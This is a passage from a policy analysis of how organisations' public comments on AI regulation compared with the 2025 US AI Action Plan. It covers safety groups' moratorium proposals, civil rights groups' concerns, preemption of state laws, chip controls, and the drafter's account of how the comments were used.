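The Trump administration had asked for help to stay ahead, an awkward request for people who think the race itself is dangerous. FLI presented its proposed moratorium as a way to "protect the presidency" from rogue AI or rival authorities. Jason Van Beek, who wrote the submission, had spent 20 years advising John Thune, by then the Republican leader of the Senate. He borrowed the executive order's phrase about "engineered social agendas" to argue for a ban on AI with superhuman powers of persuasion, and he wanted the White House Faith Office to help advise on AI. The moratorium would still have required an administration that wanted fewer restrictions to forbid American companies from building certain systems.

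In its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), ControlAI, another safety group, compared building artificial general intelligence to building the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. It argued that rushing ahead would serve none of the order's three goals (competitiveness, national security and human flourishing) because "we will all be dead".

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund accepted the AI race and proposed ways to make it less dangerous. It based its reply on *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Center for AI Safety founder Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang. It wanted location verification to be mandatory for advanced chips, and suggested that the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) could focus on enforcing export controls. It also wanted developers to report more about their frontier models, and the government to build up its ability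 to carry out cyberattacks to deter rivals from high-risk AI projects.

The Center for AI Policy, FLI, MIRI and CAIS AF all wanted officials to know more about frontier models and wanted to keep dangerous technology away from hostile states or criminals. They disagreed about whether that would be enough. CAIS AF hoped that threats would keep the race stable. This resembles one of the futures MIRI's researchers rejected, in which countries hold each other back through sabotage and deterrence.

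China is also the biggest problem for a moratorium, because Chinese companies could carry on if only American ones stopped. FLI did not propose an agreement with China. MIRI did call for coordination. So did Chilukuri and colleagues at CNAS, who wanted regular talks with China about AI security. Their position was less predictable because they shared the administration's goal of dominance, but they evidently thought both countries faced some of the same dangers.

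### Decisions about people

The rights groups described harms that were already happening. CDT cited press reports about an algorithm that cut people's health care in Arkansas and a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Federal agencies had reported 2,133 uses of AI in 2024, three times as many as the year before. Some were as harmless as copy-editing, and CDT wanted agencies to save their strictest checks for systems that affect people's safety, liberty or legal rights.

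Agencies would test such systems before and after introducing them, including for bias against legally protected groups. Anyone affected by a high-risk system would receive notice and a chance to appeal. The Justice Department would tell defendants when AI had produced evidence against them or a lead in the investigation. Some military and intelligence uses have to stay secret, so CDT proposed an independent body in the executive branch with access to classified information.

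CDT took this program largely from President Trump. It quoted two executive orders from his first term, one of which told agencies to use AI in a way that protected "privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, and American values". It complained that the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was reportedly using AI to help decide on layoffs and spending cuts without telling the public how. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had similar concerns, and wrote that no "secret and untested algorithms" should decide who keeps a job or who gets refuge in the United States. But it wanted narrow rules for generative AI, a position closer to that of the companies.

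The rights groups and the companies held very different views on state laws. CDT did not discuss preemption, but it praised states that had set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition, objected to preemption when President Trump later issued an executive order against state AI laws. The coalition's president, Maya Wiley, said in the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States* that automated systems had wrongly kept countless people from housing, health care and jobs. She refused to support "a ban on local protections while there are no federal safeguards". This is a good answer to companies that complained about a patchwork of state laws, because a strong national law would fix the patchwork, while preemption without one would leave people with less protection.

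### What "safety" should mean

The safety groups' main argument for acting early is that some mistakes are permanent. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone, or take back a model that terrorists have already downloaded. The argument's weaknesses are that it requires costly measures before anyone can show they are necessary and gives little guidance on when to stop.

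The rights groups had evidence of harm, and the victims often have no way to protect themselves. A person who loses a benefit, for example, may never find out that software made the decision. In July 2025 The Leadership Conference (2025) responded to an executive order on "woke AI" by arguing that the real distinction was between AI that discriminates and AI that works for people. Groups can hold these concerns and still expect AI to become powerful. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) and other civil rights groups began their joint reply by predicting "extremely powerful AI systems and agents" within a few years.

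A government can work on both problems, as CDT asked NIST to do, though work on one takes staff and money from the other. The two sides disagreed, however, about open-weight models. FLI asked NIST to identify models that could help with catastrophic cyberattacks or biological weapons, and wanted export controls on those models, including open ones. CDT objected to such proposals because export limits on open models amount to a ban on releasing them, since people anywhere can download them. It thought the evidence did not yet justify a ban. Like Meta, it expected Chinese models to fill the gap, and it warned that these might contain hidden backdoors. CDT wanted the government to monitor open models in case restrictions became necessary. That is reasonable if officials spot a dangerous model before its release, but CDT did not propose requiring developers to submit models for testing first.

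Other respondents thought delay was the greater danger. The Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) calls for "permissionless" development, in which nobody needs approval to build AI, and compares AI to agriculture, printing and electricity. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity in advance, and a regulator who required proof of safety first would have blocked many of them. People who lose out from such delays rarely know it, so they don't complain. Paperwork can also do damage without making anyone safer, as OpenAI's complaint about slow federal approvals suggests.

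This is a strong objection to requiring approval for ordinary products, where people can correct mistakes as they appear. It is weaker against the safety groups, who fear mistakes that can't be corrected. It is weaker still against CDT's proposals for notice and appeal, because people can only correct an unfair decision if they know about it and can challenge it. In November 2025, OSTP was asking which existing rules held AI back, and the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Comment Letter on RFI Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that weakening civil rights law would not speed up innovation. CDT also argued that people adopt AI faster when they trust it. Federal uses of AI tripled in 2024, while the Biden order was in force, which fits the view that safeguards need not prevent adoption. But this doesn't show that safeguards helped, and some of the increase may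 only reflect better reporting.

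## How far the comments shaped the Plan

Many commenters had asked for something that the White House backed in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), such as faster permits, open-weight models or government testing of frontier models. The administration already wanted several of these things before the consultation, so the overlap does not show that the comments had much effect.

### The Plan and the three orders

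The Plan has 23 pages of text, divided into three "pillars". The innovation pillar covers regulation, open models, research, and the use of AI by companies, civilian agencies and the armed forces. The infrastructure pillar covers data centers, electricity, chip factories, cybersecurity, and training for workers such as electricians. The international pillar covers exports, chip controls, tests for national security risks, and biosecurity.

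Dean Ball, who did most of the drafting as an adviser at OSTP, said the Plan makes more than 90 recommendations. He described the work in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview recorded a few weeks after he left the government. He tried to choose actions that agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets. But agencies don't have to take them, because the Plan is a "'should' type document" that contains no "shalls".

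President Trump also issued three executive orders that day, which do bind federal agencies. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, summarises them:

- "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" restricts agencies to language models that seek truth and are ideologically neutral. A developer can meet the neutrality requirement by releasing certain information about its model, such as test results.
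- "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" eases federal rules and offers financial support to projects that need more than 100 megawatts or have $500 million from their main sponsor.
- "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" creates a program to sell American chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad.

### Requests and outcomes

In the table below, "granted" means that the administration recommended roughly what commenters wanted, not that an agency went on to do it.

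| Request | Outcome | Page | What the Plan contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | Partly granted | 3 | Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding money |
| Treat AI training as fair use | Absent | – | No mention of copyright |
| Tighten chip controls | Partly granted | 21 | Better enforcement and possible location checks, but no new limits on AI chips |
| Test frontier models for security risks | Granted | 22 | Tests by CAISI "in partnership with frontier AI developers" |
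| Provide more power and faster permits | Granted | 14–16 | Exemptions from environmental review, federal land, grid upgrades |
| Support open-weight models | Granted | 4–5 | A "supportive environment", with release left to the developer |
| Improve security at AI companies | Partly granted | 12, 16 | Help against hackers and insiders; new standards for high-security government data centers |
| Fund research on understanding and controlling AI | Granted | 9–10 | A program led by the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA |
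| Screen orders for DNA | Partly granted | 23 | A screening requirement for institutions with federal research funding |
| Set binding safeguards for high-risk uses | Refused | 3 | A warning not to "smother" AI in bureaucracy |
| Pass a federal privacy law | Absent | – | Privacy only in narrow contexts, such as scientific data |

The companies that wanted preemption got about as much as the White House could give them without Congress, which had just left a moratorium on state AI laws out of its budget bill. The administration added a qualification they had not requested, writing that it should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The Plan does not define a prudent law or a burdensome one, so agencies have a lot of room to decide which states lose federal money.

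The Plan did not address copyright, but in his speech announcing it, President Trump argued that enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation, the IAPP reported. The omission left the question to the courts, as the News/Media Alliance had wanted. The thousands of individuals who wanted stronger protection did not get it from the Plan.

The Plan's recommendations on chips are mostly about catching smugglers. Ball explained that the Plan deliberately avoids specifying which chips to restrict, because the Commerce Department writes those rules. Anthropic and the Institute for Progress had wanted controls on Nvidia's H20, but the administration lifted the ban on selling it to China in the same month it published the Plan. Anthropic objected that the H20 would make up for China's "otherwise major shortage of AI chips".

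Federal testing under the Plan is voluntary, as OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum preferred. The Center for AI Policy had proposed compulsory audits instead. Anthropic welcomed the testing but also wanted a requirement that developers report publicly on their safety tests. The Plan includes neither the moratorium nor the off-switches that the Future of Life Institute proposed.

Rights groups got the least of what they asked for. CDT had asked NIST to give discrimination as much attention as biological weapons in its work on AI risks. The White House instead recommended removing references to "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", misinformation and climate change from NIST's risk framework. It also asked NIST to help agencies test whether their AI systems comply with existing law. Those tests could cover discrimination, but people affected by the systems would get no new right to be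 notified or to appeal.

### Comparisons with the comments as a whole

The IAPP compared the Plan with the comments from 755 organisations and found broad agreement in three areas: AI education and retraining, energy and data centers, and cooperation between government and industry. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, wanted schools and universities to teach AI across subjects, while Amazon and Google put more emphasis on retraining workers. The administration recommended both kinds of training.

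The IAPP attributed other parts of the Plan mainly to the administration. Few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority. The White House also emphasised chip manufacturing, export controls and military AI more than commenters had. It recommended a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under President Biden, and of final orders against companies, to find any that unduly burden AI.

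The Plan omits guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses, which were three of the organisations' most common priorities. The omission of guardrails is the most striking, because the IAPP found some support for them even among organisations that agreed with the administration about faster development.

Looking for trends across hundreds of comments, as the IAPP did, can hide a request from a few powerful organisations. The IAPP listed the pressure on state laws among the administration's own ideas, although OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had all asked for preemption. It also thought the White House went further than commenters by cutting environmental rules, but OpenAI had suggested exempting some projects from environmental review.

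Karakanta and colleagues also compared the topics in the comments with those in the Plan. They concluded that the Plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gives less space to individuals' concerns. This result fits the table, but their method detects shared subjects better than shared opinions. Comments from a group that wants more regulation and from a company that wants less can both resemble a document that discusses regulation at length.

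### The drafter's account

Ball is the best source on how the comments shaped the Plan, because he "held the pen" and settled disagreements between agencies. He told Statecraft that many comments were "very helpful" and some were "extremely useful". He cited specific, practical advice on power for data centers, which helped him learn the subject quickly. He also read comments from groups he would never have thought of, including some representing dairy farmers. He had hoped to write a section on agriculture but did not find enough proposals he was confident about.

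Comparing texts could not detect this sort of influence, because the drafter may learn from a comment how data centers get their power without repeating any of its wording. But Ball did not name any recommendation that he took from a comment, and he said he had done most of the research for the Plan before he joined the White House.

He also said that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the final version. OSTP had received the comments by mid-March, so they could have affected that draft. The public discussion that began when OSTP released the comments on 24 April, including the Institute for Progress's analysis, came too late to change most of the Plan.

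Ball spent the next two and a half months negotiating the wording with federal agencies. He sent each agency the recommendations that concerned it, with the paragraph explaining them. By his count, this meant 20 or even 40 negotiations at once, and he used AI to predict the agencies' objections. Other White House offices saw the whole draft about a month before publication. Federal officials could therefore correct the draft, but the commenters never saw it.

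Ball discussed by name the Institute for Progress's proposal to offer companies federal land in return for better security. The Plan makes federal land available, but not in return for better security. Ball didn't think a shortage of land was holding data centers back, and he worried about what a future government might write into the leases. The institute had evidently got him to consider its idea, though not necessarily through its submission, since the interviewer works there and had known Ball for some time.

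Anthropic wrote on the day the Plan came out that "many of the plan's recommendations" reflected its submission. It pointed to faster permits, simpler government purchasing, more use of AI in defense, and tests for national security risks. The Plan and the submission do overlap on these points, but Anthropic did not say that the government had told it where the recommendations came from. It also had an interest in looking influential and staying on good terms with the administration.

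### Why a match proves little

The simplest explanation for many of the matches is that the administration and the commenters wanted the same things. President Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day in office and created a National Energy Dominance Council on 14 February, a month before the deadline for comments. He would probably have supported power for data centers even if nobody had written in. Companies also knew from the notice what the administration wanted to hear, so the administration influenced some of what they wrote.

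Many of the Plan's ideas were older than the consultation. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force published 89 recommendations on AI. According to the House Science Committee, many of them align with the Plan, including calls for more computing power for researchers, AI education in schools and better testing.

It is also hard to credit any one commenter with a policy that many requested. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, found that the submissions it reviewed converged on several themes, including energy, state laws and export controls. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted more electricity, the Plan might have been the same without any one of their letters.

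Large companies can also press their case in private. Tran and colleagues note that the AI industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. A company might make a proposal in its comment and repeat it in a meeting, and the official might be persuaded by the meeting rather than the comment. Because the government can reuse comments without attribution, there are no credits that could have settled which of the two influenced the Plan.

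Even when the Plan matches a request, it is hard to tell whether the request influenced it. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, asked for a center where organizations could share information about AI-related cyber threats. On page 18 of the Plan, the White House recommended an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center", led by the Department of Homeland Security, to spread warnings across critical infrastructure such as power and water. But banks and other industries have run centers with almost the same name since the late 1990s, so extending the model to AI was a fairly obvious step. Anthropic had also asked for channels to share intelligence about threats, and the recommendation has no footnote to show where it came from.

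More distinctive details would be better evidence of influence. The White House also recommended commodity-style markets where startups and academics could buy computing power for immediate or future use, and a program to sequence the genomes of organisms on federal land. If a comment described one of these ideas in similar detail, coincidence would be less likely, though Ball might still have come across the idea in his earlier research.

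Some descriptions of the Plan leave out these difficulties. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, a reaction from the R Street Institute think tank, calls the Plan "the product of" the request for information. The House Science Committee wrote that it "incorporates the feedback from more than 10,000 public comments". The committee's footnote for this claim cites a White House announcement from April 2025, three months before the Plan came out. No plan could incorporate every comment, because OpenAI and the artists wanted opposite things.

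### Research on public comments

Tran and colleagues do not name the requests for comment they studied, but this consultation is almost certainly one of them. They downloaded comments from NITRD and collected 13,698 in total, a number that would be hard to reach without the 10,068 submitted to this consultation.

Tran and colleagues found that universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length. This counts against the theory that companies get their way by overwhelming officials with technical information, at least in their comments. It does not show which groups got what they wanted, because the study did not measure the comments' effect on officials.

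Earlier studies disagree about how comments influence agency rules. The first ones found little evidence that businesses had more influence than other commenters. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, with more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced groups, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence. Studies that use computers to compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found at most weak links between them. In a survey, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, which Ball also said he found useful.

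Most of these studies concern binding rules, where agencies have greater obligations to commenters. OSTP's drafters did not have to justify their choices, so they could more easily ignore a good comment or adopt one.

### Records that might settle the question

Early drafts, or officials' notes on the comments, would be much better evidence. In November 2026, OSTP's public documents page listed no drafts of the Plan and no summary of the comments. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. OSTP's *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* (2026) records 239 requests in the 2025 fiscal year and only two full-time staff to handle them. OSTP does not publish a log of requests, so outsiders cannot easily see whether someone has already asked for the drafts.

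The law also lets agencies withhold many internal drafts, and anyone who asks may wait a long time. In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records on federal oversight of frontier models from several offices, including OSTP. The White House's cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). Ball pointed out that the law also affects what federal employees say, so the files may not give a full account.

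### After publication

The Plan's first recommendation was another consultation, which OSTP opened on 24 September 2025. OSTP asked which federal laws and regulations hinder the development or use of AI (Lerman and Nguyen, 2025, *Advancing AI Action Plan OSTP Seeks Comment on Regulatory Barriers*). This question was much narrower than the one in February, and it invited people to name rules to remove rather than propose new protections.

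Agencies acted on some of the requests the administration had granted. The House Science Committee reported that the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to an Allen Institute for AI project to build open models for science. By November 2026, OSTP had also issued a national policy on screening DNA orders.

President Trump went further than the Plan on state laws in December 2025 by signing an executive order against them. That month he also loosened the chip controls again, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, to approved customers in China. Federal testing was still voluntary in August 2026, when Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the text of a new framework for reviewing frontier models before release.
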